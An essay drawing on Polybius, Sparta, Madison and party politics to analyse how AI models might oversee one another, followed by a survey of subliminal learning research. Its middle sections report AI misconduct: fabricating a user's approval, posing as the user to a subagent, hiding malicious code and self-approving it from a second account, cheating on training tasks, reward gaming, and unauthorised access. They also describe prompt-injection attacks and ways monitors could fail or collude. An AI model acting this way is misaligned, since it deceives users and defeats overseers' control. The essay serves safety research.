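Leading senators expected trouble from Julius Caesar and tried to give him a consular colleague who would resist him. Suetonius says that they collected money to bribe voters for Marcus Bibulus, and that even the famously upright Cato agreed it was for the good of the state. Bibulus won. Suetonius also says that Caesar privately agreed with Crassus and with Pompey, Rome's most successful general, that nothing should happen in public affairs that displeased any of the three.

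Pompey and Crassus held no magistracy in 59 BC, but Pompey had thousands of former soldiers waiting for land, and Crassus had money and close ties to the public tax contractors. Caesar was consul and had a cooperative tribune, Publius Vatinius. When the senate obstructed a land bill for the soldiers and the poor, Caesar took it directly to the people. The other consul, Bibulus, arrived with three friendly tribunes to block the vote. According to Plutarch, the crowd emptied a basket of dung over his head, smashed the rods of office his attendants carried and wounded two of the tribunes. Bibulus went home and stayed there for most of the year, and wits began to date documents to the consulship of "Julius and Caesar" instead of Caesar and Bibulus. From home, Bibulus sent out announcements that the omens were unfavourable and that public business was therefore invalid.

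The pact also removed the needs that Polybius thought made the checks work. Tax contractors normally had to ask the senate for relief, but Caesar had the people cancel a third of what they owed. The senate also normally had a say in how a general settled conquered territory, and it had held up Pompey's settlement in Asia for more than two years. Caesar had the people approve it. Vatinius then carried a law that gave Caesar command in northern Italy and Illyricum for five years, so Caesar did not have to ask the senate each year for an extension.

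Octavius lost his veto through an open vote. Bibulus kept all his powers as consul but could not use them, because Caesar and his partners controlled the crowd, the soldiers and the tribune whose help he would have needed. The senators had made sure that the two consuls would be opponents, but one determined opponent could not overcome an agreement that included everyone else who mattered. The partners did not need a common background or a long friendship to work together, since Pompey and Crassus had been rivals for years.

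### Sparta's quarrelling kings

Sparta had two kings at a time, with the same powers. As Lane notes, each came from a different royal house. The houses claimed a common ancestor, and in Herodotus's account they came from twin brothers who quarrelled all their lives and whose descendants continued the quarrel.

Aristotle thought that the Spartans relied on this hostility. In the second book of the *Politics* he writes that their lawgiver evidently did not believe he could make men good, so the Spartans used to send personal enemies out together as envoys and thought that strife between the kings kept the city safe. An envoy who disliked his companion would have been glad to report him. A king would also have been glad to report the other king, since he could not expect to inherit the other's throne and his own house gained standing when the other house was in disgrace.

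This is good evidence that a common ancestry need not make office-holders lenient towards one another. But Aristotle reports only what the Spartans believed, and he is criticising them for it. He would have preferred them to choose each king for the way he had lived. Herodotus shows the harm that rivalry between the kings could do. In about 506 BC King Cleomenes led an army against Athens, but his fellow king Demaratus disagreed with him and went home. The allies left too, and the campaign collapsed. The Spartans then made a rule that only one king should go out with the army, which prevented such quarrels on campaign but left no rival to watch the king in command. Rivals also have a motive to find fault even where there is none, and to remove anyone who finds fault with them. Some years later Cleomenes got rid of Demaratus by having a go-between persuade the priestess at Delphi to declare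 him illegitimate.

### Hobbes, Adams and Madison

In *De Cive*, written shortly before the English Civil War, Thomas Hobbes argues that dividing power among several bodies does not benefit the subject. While the bodies agree, they can do whatever a single ruler could do to him, and once they disagree, the state falls back into civil war. The pact of 59 BC fits the first case, and the killing of Tiberius Gracchus fits the second. The best answer to Hobbes is that most cases lie in between. Two bodies can agree on nearly everything and still obstruct each other over a particular law or appointment, and Rome had such disputes for a long time before anyone was killed over one.

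In his *Defence of the Constitutions* of 1787, John Adams warned that the rich and well-born would soon overpower the honest members of a popular assembly. He wanted to put the most eminent of them in a separate senate, and called this a kind of ostracism, after the Athenian practice of exiling over-powerful men. Rome did not confine its nobles in this way. They had the senate and most of the consulships, and they could also become tribunes. Adams's remedy keeps one group from occupying every office, but it relies on that group's influence staying within the senate, and rich men who cannot sit in an assembly can still pay for the election of those who do.

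In *Federalist* 51, published in 1788 to win support for the new American constitution, James Madison looked for a remedy in office-holders' own ambitions, arguing that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition". A member of the legislature should find that defending its powers also advances his own career. Madison therefore wanted each branch to have as little control as possible over who served in the others and what they were paid. Polybius had counted the consul's dependence on the senate for his army's pay among Rome's most useful checks, but Madison thought that kind of dependence let one branch control the will of another.

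In *Federalist* 62, Madison adds that a second legislative chamber helps only if the two chambers do not conspire, and that they are less likely to conspire the more they differ in character. He therefore recommends making them as different as they can be while still able to work together. He offers this as common sense and does not try to measure it. Octavius and Tiberius were very alike as office-holders and still clashed, so likeness alone does not guarantee collusion, though it may make collusion easier.

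### When one party holds two branches

In *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006), the American legal scholars Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued that Madison's mechanism had largely failed. Nothing in the constitution makes members of Congress care more about the power of Congress than about particular policies or winning the next election, and they soon became more loyal to their parties than to Congress. A member of the majority who exposes a president of the same party damages the party on which their seat depends, but gains by exposing a president of the other party. Levinson and Pildes conclude that when parties are internally united and far apart from each other, competition between the branches may almost disappear if one party controls them, even though the constitution has not changed.

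Some of their evidence comes from David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran, who found that Congress wrote laws giving executive agencies less discretion when the other party held the presidency. The legal powers were the same either way, so the difference probably came from party.

Some evidence points the other way. In *Divided We Govern*, David Mayhew counted major laws and highly publicised investigations of the executive from 1946 to 1990, and found about as many when one party controlled both branches as when control was split. A party can also oppose its own president. In 1937 Franklin Roosevelt asked Congress to let him add judges to the Supreme Court. Democrats held about three-quarters of the Senate, but it voted 70 to 20 to send the bill back to committee, which effectively ended the plan.

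This reply is strong against the claim that a shared party always disables a check, but Levinson and Pildes make the narrower claim that checks are likely to fail when parties are cohesive. The Democrats of 1937 were divided, because Southern conservatives often voted against Roosevelt's supporters, and this division lasted through most of the years that Mayhew studied. Whether a check holds therefore depends on how closely members' fortunes are tied together, and the party label is only a rough guide to that. Levinson and Pildes suggest giving the opposition party its own powers to investigate, as some parliaments do, so that the people who hold the check gain from using it.

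### Interest, upbringing and agreement

Office-holders who belong to one group may fail to check one another because they have agreed not to, the same exposure would harm them all, or they have learned to see nothing wrong. These causes often occur together, but they leave different evidence and need different remedies.

An explicit agreement requires the partners to communicate and to have something to exchange, so other people can discover it and the partners can fall out. Caesar had married his daughter Julia to Pompey in the year of the pact, but she died in 54 BC. Crassus died fighting the Parthians the following year, and by 49 BC Caesar and Pompey were at war. Keeping office-holders apart, or giving one of them a reason to betray the others, works specifically against such agreements.

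Office-holders who share an interest can protect each other without communicating. After 149 BC, senators sat as jurors when provincials accused Roman governors of extortion, and the governors were senators too. Gaius Gracchus, Tiberius's brother, gave the juries to the wealthy class below the senate. Jurors from this class had ties to the tax contractors, and in 92 BC they convicted Publius Rutilius Rufus, who had protected the people of Asia from those contractors. He spent his exile among the provincials he had supposedly robbed. Changing the juries had only changed whose misconduct went unpunished. A remedy has to make the judge someone who does not gain from the offence, or who gains from exposing it, as a Spartan king did when his rival was disgraced.

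Shared upbringing most resembles a shared training lineage. It is harder to detect because a person who sees no fault has nothing to hide and leaves no record of missing it. Thornton's *La costituzione mista in Polibio* cites Arnaldo Momigliano's observation that Polybius praises the noble funerals but doesn't mention that certain families used them to reassert their traditional right to power. A young noble in the audience could learn courage and honesty, but also that high office naturally belonged to families like his own.

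An upbringing of this kind can also make office-holders less lenient towards their own relatives. Polybius admired Roman magistrates who had put their own sons to death, contrary to every law or custom, because they valued the good of the state above family ties. But a shared upbringing doesn't protect against faults it doesn't teach people to recognise, and neither does rivalry between people raised the same way. The two Spartan royal houses quarrelled for centuries over wars and successions without helping the helots, the serfs whose labour supported them both.

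## What would such checks look like among AI overseers?

The two Spartan royal houses shared a blind spot, but each king had followers who could help him hinder the other. An AI overseer has only the powers its designers give it. Some overseers produce a score that a person may or may not read, while others can stop a command before it runs. How far a group of overseers can restrain anything depends on these powers as well as on their training.

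### Five ways to arrange overseers

In the simplest check, one model judges another's work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives an example from the training of Claude Mythos 5.1. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, read samples of Mythos 5.1's attempts at training tasks. It judged whether Mythos 5.1 had tried to get answers or hidden tests from outside the task's materials, and whether training had rewarded the attempt. In one large group of coding tasks, it found rewarded cheating in about 0.06% of attempts, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier Claude models. Unrewarded attempts to cheat were far more common. A judge's figures also depend on its instructions. For example, Anthropic told Opus 4.8 to ignore tasks that mentioned a grader when counting how often Mythos 5.1 reasoned about being graded.

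A voting panel puts the same question to several judges and combines their answers. If a majority must object, a lone judge can't stop the work, whether its objection is mistaken or correct. If one objection is enough, every judge's false alarms interrupt the work. John Wentworth's *Godzilla Strategies* (2022) argues against relying on AI systems to police one another. In a reply to the essay, an engineer suggests using both rules. Each overseer reports its worry as a number between 0 and 1, and the watched model is switched off if one number passes a high threshold or several pass a lower one. With thresholds of 0.9 and 0.6, say, one overseer at 0.95 or three at 0.65 would trigger the shutdown.

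Other overseers can stop an action directly. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The company then built a classifier, a program that sorts its input into categories, to monitor its tests as they run. When the classifier detects an attempt to break out of the test environment, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A safeguard called auto mode screens Claude agents' commands in a similar way.

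In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed debate, in which two models argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Each model wins by persuading the judge, so each gains by exposing the other's false statements. Irving and his colleagues hoped that a judge who couldn't work out the answer alone could still tell which side's false statements had been exposed. A reader of *Godzilla Strategies* points out that debate suits claims about "all" or "some" cases. If one model claims that every line of a program is safe, for example, its opponent can pick the most suspicious line and make the first model defend it.

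Developers can also give planning, acting and reviewing to separate models. Eric Drexler proposes this division for large undertakings in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025). In his proposal, models compete to propose and criticise plans. People choose a plan, with advice from AI systems that compete to find problems. Specialised agents carry it out in small steps, while other systems monitor the budget, milestones and regulatory compliance, and report to people. Drexler compares this arrangement to an ordinary human organisation.

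### Whose models watch whose?

Anthropic has published enough to show what such checks would look like for its own models. The overseers it names are also Claude models, and most are older than the model they inspect.

| What Anthropic inspects | Overseer | What happens to a finding |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1's attempts at training tasks | Claude Opus 4.8 | Staff can repair or remove tasks that reward cheating |
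| Its own staff's use of Claude agents | Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 | Software filters the alerts, and researchers read about 50 cases a week |
| The draft assessment of Mythos 5.1's alignment | Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic publishes the review and replies to it |

In its April 2026 risk update on an earlier model, Mythos Preview, Anthropic acknowledges that the Claude models it used extensively as graders, monitors and scorers could have cooperated with Mythos Preview to hide evidence that its aims differed from its developer's. The company thinks this unlikely. Its researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts, a substantial minority of which they chose by random sampling, text searches and other methods that don't rely on a model's scores. They found few important misses and no sign of deliberate tampering. Random sampling is the right method here because a dishonest scorer can't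 influence which transcripts it selects. But tens of hours of reading will mostly reveal frequent failures and could easily miss a rare one.

The monitoring also covered only part of what Anthropic's agents did. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's report, lists the rates. Opus 4.6 read all the output that included written reasoning from the most common agent software. Opus 4.8 read a quarter of the consequential actions taken through common coding software, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that showed signs of tool use. In one incident, an agent working for an employee the monitoring didn't cover started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many computing jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic has since extended the monitoring to most other internal use of agents.

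In the most ambitious of these uses, Mythos 5 reviewed the assessment of its successor. Anthropic gave it a near-final draft and access to many internal discussions, and asked whether the draft left out anything important. Mythos 5 judged the draft accurate but objected to some omissions. For example, staff had grouped one incident with two similar observations, but the draft covered those two only in aggregate. Anthropic printed the objection and replied that it needed a third party's approval to describe the two observations. The review was a kind of check because it could embarrass Anthropic, but the company chose the reviewer, wrote its instructions and decided to publish its answer.

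Trębacz and colleagues reported that OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write code and to review it. Google and other companies may do this differently. Anthropic concedes that external evaluators detected the recent cybersecurity incidents, which its internal tests had missed. External evaluators also detected a milder case in which Fable 5.1 read files outside its test environment.

### Safety from systems that nobody trusts

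Drexler's case for mutual checks assumes that all the systems might be untrustworthy. He argues that collusion among them is difficult and that designers can make it more so. He is responding to the familiar objection that very capable AI systems would band together against the people using them, so adding overseers would add accomplices. Collusion is easiest among a few similar actors who communicate freely, deal with one another repeatedly and can see what the others do. It is much harder among many different actors with opposed objectives and few ways to communicate, especially if a single defector can spoil the plan.

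Suppose a model gives a deceptive answer and ten critics examine it. If any one of them can expose the deception, the model needs all ten to stay silent. It can't arrange this if it can't message them, and it can't return the favour later if each critic handles one question at a time and keeps no memory of the last. Drexler thinks developers have practical reasons to build systems like this anyway, since competing proposals give better answers and a variety of critics catches more bad answers. Caesar's pact of 59 BC had nearly all the features that Drexler would remove. It had only three partners, they could meet in private and exchange favours over many months, and the consul who opposed them could not stop it.

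This is persuasive about collusion that depends on bargaining. But Drexler's list of conditions that help colluders includes "similarity of actors", such as shared histories and objectives. Ten copies of one model might all approve a deceptive answer for the same reason, without communicating or trading favours, and cutting the channels between them would not prevent it. His argument is also mainly about critics that recognise a deception and might conceal it. For a fault that none of them recognises, he offers only the advice to make the critics different.

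A stricter scheme, proposed in 2026, requires the overseers to differ. Separate organisations would each build a highly capable system, with its own design and training, and the systems would monitor one another. No system could take a significant action until several others agreed, and the others would scrutinise any system that departed from the consensus. Supporters compare this to the separation of powers, which does not rely on virtuous officials. No single system would need to have exactly the right values, as long as the systems did not all fail in the same way. To cause a catastrophe, more than half of them would have to become harmful, hide it from the others and stay coordinated for a long time. More capable systems would be better at deceiving one another, but also at detecting deception.

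Supporters admit several weaknesses. Systems with separate origins might still arrive at the same aims, such as keeping themselves running. They might coordinate without exchanging messages, through markets or people's predictable reactions. People would have to settle disagreements between the systems, and an advanced system might be very good at presenting the evidence in its own favor. If the systems could shut one another down, one might do so to avoid being shut down first.

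Hobbes's complaint about divided government also applies here. Requiring several systems to agree before acting is safe when doing nothing is safe, as it usually is with a proposed change to software. But it could be disastrous if the systems were still disagreeing while someone attacked a power grid.

Requiring two parties to agree is also worthless if one of them can supply both approvals. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute tested models with their normal safeguards removed and access to the live internet. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, one agent hid malicious code inside a real bug fix, submitted it to a public software project, and then approved the change from a second account it controlled.

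### Godzilla against Mega-Godzilla

Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks using AIs to check other AIs is misguided, whether through debate or by having one AI oversee another. He compares it to a plan to "ask Godzilla to prevent Mega-Godzilla from terrorizing Japan". His main point is that nobody can recover from a failure. People turn to an AI overseer because they can't notice the relevant problems themselves, so if the overseer fails, nobody else can notice. Fixing each known way the plan could fail doesn't reassure him, because he expects the trouble to come from something nobody listed.

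The engineer who suggested the two thresholds works for a company that builds reliable data storage from unreliable parts, and thought a reliable safeguard could be built from unreliable AIs in the same way. The overseer could be limited to one output, a signal to switch the other model off. If it failed, people would be no worse off than without it, and if it worked, they could find out what had gone wrong. The engineer conceded that people might take more risks because they trusted the safeguard, and that the watched model might learn to evade detection if developers kept retraining it after each shut-off.

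Wentworth replied that storage engineers have an exact theory of how many wrong bits a given code can detect or correct, and that alignment has nothing comparable. He also expected the failures of AI overseers to be "extremely highly correlated". If the watched model began to think in a new way, the overseers could all fail at the same time because none had learned to recognise it. Another reader of *Godzilla Strategies* added that safety engineering depends heavily on failures being random and mostly independent.

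Another reply, closer to Polybius, is that small states get better treatment when several great powers want their allegiance, and politicians behave better when rivals could replace them. This reply takes the total amount of monster as fixed, so the choice is between two copies of one monster and two different monsters. With two different ones, people can help whichever treats them better. Wentworth doubted that human help would matter much to systems far stronger than people. Another reader noted that competition among the powerful can also make them exploit the weak more ruthlessly, and that much depends on whether the weak can choose between them.

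One reader proposed starting with something people understand, an ordinary Tokyo policeman, and having each generation of overseers control a slightly stronger one. Wentworth thought that something would certainly go wrong in a chain of a hundred such links. The reader answered that a single broken link would be survivable if there were many interlinked chains.

Anthropic's use of older models to watch newer ones resembles this chain, and one of its checks has already missed problems. The company had run older, less capable models on the training tasks in which Claude operates a computer's screen and mouse, to check them for ways to cheat. Those models could not find some of the ways that Mythos 5.1 later found. When Anthropic audited the tasks again, around half of them rewarded cheating or left an opening for it. The company has since learned that weaker models find more of these openings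 when given much more computing time.

The engineer's reply deals well with the fear of two monsters loose in Tokyo, since an overseer that can only press a switch can do little harm. It leaves open whether all the overseers will fail together. Both sides argued that point from principle and analogy, but resolving it takes measurements.

### AI as one power among four

In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) apply the idea of checks to society as a whole. They argue that some AI systems have become a fourth power beside the people, the state and private enterprises. They count something as an actor if others must adjust their behaviour to it, treat its outputs as decisions and cannot easily bypass it. They don't mean that these systems are conscious or deserve legal rights. Their model is Madison's constitution, which divides authority between central and local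 bodies.

They list ways each power can check each of the others. The people can refuse to use an AI system, and the state can ban it or require a switch to turn it off. Enterprises can check AI most directly, since they develop and own the systems, control the training data and can limit what a system can do. The checks listed for AI itself are odd. They include misinformation that undermines governments, the manipulation of prices and choices, and the displacement of workers. A tribune's veto could also do harm, but it stopped a particular act of the senate, whereas misinformation only harms whoever is exposed to it.

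The list has no entry for one AI system checking another, because it treats AI as a single power. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues recognise that AI systems differ, and they want public, private and open-source developers to compete. But humans would apply most of the restraints they propose, such as local vetoes over the use of AI, expiry dates on its authority, and independent bodies that can demand evidence. Their scheme could therefore work even if AI overseers were useless at checking one another.

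Their definition of an actor also helps to sort overseers. A programmer can ignore a reviewer that only leaves comments, so such a reviewer is hardly an actor. A monitor that blocks commands comes much closer, because the agent has to satisfy it, give up or find a way around it.

### The arrangements by Polybius's conditions

Polybius's three powers had different functions and resources, needed things from one another, and feared obstruction.

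| Arrangement | Do the parts have different functions? | What can one part withhold from another? | Nearest ancient parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | Yes | A good score, which counts only if someone acts on it | The people judging a consul after his year in office |
| Voting panel | No | A vote | The ten tribunes |
| Monitor that can block | Yes | Permission to act | A tribune's veto over the senate |
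| Debate | No, they take opposite sides of one task | Nothing, but each can expose the other | Sparta's rival kings |
| Separate planner, actor and reviewer | Yes | A plan, its execution or approval | The three powers |
| Independent systems that must agree | No, but they have different makers | Consent | Two consuls |

A panel of AI overseers is like the ten tribunes in that its members are of the same kind and do the same job. If it decides by majority, it is weaker than the tribunes, any one of whom could halt the senate. A designer can fix that by changing the voting rule, but no member would have anything the others lack. If the members are copies of one model, they may also all object to the same things and miss the same things.

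Most overseers also control nothing that the watched model needs. A blocking monitor is the exception, because an agent can't finish its task without permission to act. Designers could go further and have the reviewer release money, computing time or passwords a step at a time, much as the senate supplied a consul's grain. The reviewer would still need nothing from the agent, which Polybius would count as a defect. Madison would probably prefer it that way, and his argument seems stronger here, because a watched model can pressure an overseer that relies on it.

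AI overseers can see more of what they check than the Romans could. Polybius says little about how the senate would learn what a consul was doing in the field, and nobody could read the consul's thoughts. Anthropic's monitors can read an agent's commands and written reasoning, though only in the activity they cover.

Fear is harder to reproduce among AI agents. A consul held back because he could foresee trouble, but an agent that meets an obstacle sometimes looks for a way around it. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 did this in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. In one case, the model needed the user's explicit approval for a deletion that would free computing power for an experiment, and it supplied a quotation that the user had never written. In another, a user told it to post a code review, and it passed the job to a subagent, a second agent working under its direction. The subagent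 refused to act without direct orders from the user. Fable 5.1 then tried to start a new subagent with a message falsely presented as coming from the user, but auto mode blocked the command. Tiberius Gracchus had dealt with Octavius's veto in much the same way, by replacing Octavius with a client of his own. The subagent's refusal gave no protection because Fable 5.1 could try to create another subagent, while the block held because it came from a safeguard outside Fable 5.1's control.

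Training is the nearest substitute for fear, since a model becomes less likely to do what its training penalises. But the model may learn to avoid detection instead. Anthropic modified the version of its blocking classifier that it uses during training so that training would not reward models for evading the classifier.

Polybius's checks also restrain ambition, and an ambitious consul's rivals have good reason to watch him. Most AI overseers instead look for errors, such as a line of code that breaks a login or a wrong answer that looks right, which give no rival a similar reason to watch. Even in the cases of invented permission, Fable 5.1 was apparently trying to finish the user's task, and Anthropic's monitoring found no long-term deception.

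Designers can create a rival. Gray Swan, an outside security company, trains attacking agents to take control of a Claude agent by planting hidden instructions in the material it reads. Given 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios, its newest attacker succeeded at least once in 38 of them against Fable 5.1 without the extra safeguards. Every successful attack was against the older Opus 4.8, which takes over when a request trips Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filter. Such an attacker gains from every failure, as each Spartan king gained from the other's disgrace, but it finds only the kind of failure that its training rewards.

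Better design can therefore give AI overseers a veto, different functions, separate resources and even a rival, but they would still have a common owner. In February 2026, Anthropic saw signs that Mythos Preview was learning to game its rewards, so it returned to an earlier version and discarded three days of training. Nobody in Rome could restore the senate to an earlier state. This power is a great advantage when the developer is right, and it also lets the developer end a deadlock, which nobody in Polybius's Rome could do. But every overseer keeps its powers only as long as the developer wishes, and a mistake in the developer's methods can affect both the overseers and the model they watch.

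The owner also decides how to respond to an alarm. At Anthropic, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in training for longer. An overseer from another company would have a different training lineage, but the developer could still ignore it or stop using it. In this respect, the arrangement is closer to a monarchy in which the king's ministers watch one another than to a mixed constitution.

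The kind of mutual need Polybius described is easier to find between organisations. Outside evaluators need a developer's permission to test a model before its release, and Anthropic uses their findings when it decides whether to release a model. After the incidents of summer 2026, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, then resumed them with new rules for the testers. Evaluators can publish what they find. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported what Mythos 5 had done on the live internet. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts when it published its own risk report later that month.

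## What do models with a shared training lineage have in common?

Like Roman nobles with the same upbringing, two AI models can share a fault without communicating, because their training gave it to both. They may have learned from the same text, started from the same base weights, trained on answers that one model wrote, or gone through the same later training. Most experiments on these kinds of shared training measure what a model does, so they offer only indirect evidence about whether it also overlooks the same behaviour in another model.

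### The same text and the same weights

Competing developers train on many of the same web pages. If thousands of those pages repeat a false claim or an insecure coding practice, one company's model may reproduce it and another company's model may accept it. This is an inference from how developers build models. Testing it on commercial models would require retraining them without the shared pages, which is far too expensive.

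Shared training text could also give models a common flaw that is harder to notice than a false belief. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, discuss emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave in many unrelated situations. They cite evidence that this is caused by internal patterns linked to "evil" personas, which the model learned in pre-training. Two companies' models trained on text about the same villains may both contain such a persona, and a similar mistake in later training could bring it out in each.

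Models with the same base weights can share behavior as well as training data. *Open distillation of hereditary traits* (Conmy, 2026) studies how censorship passes from Alibaba's Qwen models to others. Conmy found that the Qwen base model already showed a good deal of censorship before he trained it, so he switched to a base model from Meta. An overseer built on that Qwen base would start with the same tendency and might accept another model's false denial of a historical event.

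Later training does not necessarily erase such differences. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* describes training two base models, one from Gemini and one from the open Olmo family, on the same examples. When testers repeatedly told each trained model that it was wrong, the Gemini-based one expressed significantly more negative emotion.

### Data written by another model

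Gemini models sometimes express doubt that the year is 2026. The Google DeepMind team traced most of this habit to supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the stage in which a model is trained to imitate example answers, rather than to old training text. The researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro answer 10,000 prompts from Olmo's training data, then trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on the answers. The resulting model still doubted the date. When they used the same prompts with the answers from Olmo's training data, or with answers from the Chinese models Kimi and GLM, the habit largely disappeared. A tendency to choose blackmail in a contrived test followed the same pattern.

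Only 734 of the 10,000 prompts had an answer that mentioned a date. Deleting those prompts had almost no effect on this habit, but replacing Gemini's answers to them with Olmo's removed it. Perhaps Gemini's other answers still carried the habit in a milder form, and the student model needed contrary examples to learn anything different.

Conmy found that traits can also cross from one company's model to another's. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B denied about 44% of the documented facts in a set of questions on subjects China censors. He trained Meta's small Llama 3.2 base model on 20,000 of its answers, after removing the four that a classifier flagged as sensitive. Llama's denial rate rose from about 1% to about 35%. When he added 660 prompts about China with answers from Google's more honest Gemma, the rate fell to around 5%.

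An overseer from a different company could therefore deny the same facts as the model it checks, if both were trained on Qwen's answers. Neither experiment shows how the trait gets past the filter. Conmy mentions early follow-up work suggesting that answers about politics in general may carry the censorship. The student model might also infer what sort of assistant would write such answers and imitate the rest of its character. A stranger possibility is that data can transmit a trait unrelated to its content.

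### Subliminal learning

Alex Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) restate the design in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers instruct a teacher model to take on a trait, such as loving cats and thinking about them all the time. They ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers and discard any reply that contains anything else. They then fine-tune a student model on the remaining lists, without showing it the instruction, and ask for its favourite animal. Often, the student names the teacher's animal far more frequently than it did before fine-tuning.

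Nief and colleagues largely follow the original procedure. They train each student on 10,000 lists and ask it 50 differently worded questions, 100 times each. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but in the open model Qwen2.5-7B they found it only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes.

The original experiments also suggested that a trait passes between models only when they share a base. A preference for owls passed between models from the same base but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, as Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Beyond Owls*. Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation, which Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) summarise in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. Suppose a small change to the teacher's weights has given it a preference for owls. The teacher uses the same weights to generate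 numbers, so the change slightly affects those numbers too. Under suitable conditions, a student that starts from the same weights and learns to reproduce the numbers will shift its weights in a similar direction and acquire the preference. In a network with different weights, the shift that reproduces the numbers may be unrelated to owls.

Tang and colleagues tested this condition with small open models from the Pythia and OLMo families. They varied whether teacher and student had the same starting weights (the random values a network has before pre-training) and whether the two had trained on the same text in the same order. Control students trained on numbers from a model without the trait. The table gives the share of students that favoured the teacher's animal more than any control did, and how much more probability those students typically gave that animal than their own controls did.

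| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, text in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and text | 37% | 2.5 |
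| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

A shared base is therefore not necessary, but it makes a large difference when the trait can be passed on only through numbers. Even the small gains between different Pythia models may overstate what happens in practice, because the largest gains often came after training so long that it damaged the student's language ability.

The advantage of a shared base became much less clear when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, much as two of Google's Gemma 2 models did. With this method, a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. This transfer is easier to explain, though, because the probabilities cover animal names even when the text never mentions an animal. After Tang and colleagues removed those names from the training signal, almost nothing passed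 from the smallest Pythia model they used to a larger one.

These results bear on the Gemini experiments. Google DeepMind argued that subliminal learning was an unlikely explanation, partly because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash start from different weights. That argument is weaker if subliminal learning can occur between models with different starting weights. The team's other reason, that the students did not simply copy their teacher, is stronger. The students doubted the date less often than Gemini 3.1 Pro and chose blackmail more often.

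### Is the effect an artefact of LoRA?

Researchers usually run these experiments with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the student's weights and trains a small add-on to them. The add-on's rank limits how many independent ways it can change the weights. Nief and colleagues found that the preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64. Transfer weakened at lower and higher ranks and disappeared when they retrained all the weights. They concluded that subliminal learning was a fragile by-product of LoRA. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) also found no transfer in three open models when they retrained all the weights.

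Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found a flaw in Nief and colleagues' comparison between ranks. It used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment in training, for every rank, but small add-ons need a larger rate. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate for each rank, the peak in the middle disappeared and the smallest add-ons transferred the most. With 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 add-on named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully retrained student. With 500,000 lists, the fully retrained student also acquired a strong preference for cats.

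Other studies also found that transfer does not require LoRA. Tang and colleagues saw transfer in a fully retrained Pythia model, as did Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) in *Subliminal Steering*. Morgulis and Hewitt gave the teacher its trait by directly altering its internal activity instead of instructing it.

Feng and colleagues suggest that acquiring a preference for cats is a simple change that lets a student fit many of the teacher's numbers at once. A student with plenty of capacity and few examples can memorise the lists instead. The simple change is easier if capacity is small or there are very many examples. This is still a hypothesis, but one of their results supports it. Students with large add-ons acquired less of the preference from forty passes through the same 10,000 lists than from two passes through 25,800 different lists.

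The claim that LoRA causes the effect has therefore failed. But for their main results, Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate that produced the strongest trait while the student still wrote coherently, so their figures are better evidence of how strong the effect can become than of what a developer should expect from ordinary training.

Nief and colleagues also found that transfer depends heavily on context, and the correction about learning rates does not affect this finding. One student model was trained on numbers from a teacher that favored wolves, with Qwen's standard opening instruction in place. The student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the same instruction, but in only 12.9% with no instruction, compared with 8.9% before training. An auditor who tested the student without that instruction could easily conclude that it had picked up almost none of the teacher's preference.

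So a trait can pass from one model to another through data with no visible sign of it. The effect is usually strongest between models with a common base, and seemingly minor technical choices can make it appear or disappear. None of these experiments measures how often it happens when companies train commercial models.

### Related traits and more complex ones

A student may also pick up something other than its teacher's trait. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave teachers preferences for particular colours, cities and animals, with 30 options in each category, and measured how the student's preference for all 30 changed. In 75.3% of 900 cases, the student's preference for some other option increased more than its preference for the teacher's favourite. That option was often closely related to the favourite. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald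 increased its student's preference for green more than for emerald.

Early in training, the student's preferences for red, crimson, scarlet and vermilion all rose by similar amounts. By the end, its typical probability of answering "red", which had started out very low, was roughly 50,000 times that of a control student. Its probability of answering "vermilion" was less than 20% higher than the control's, so a test for vermilion alone would have found very little.

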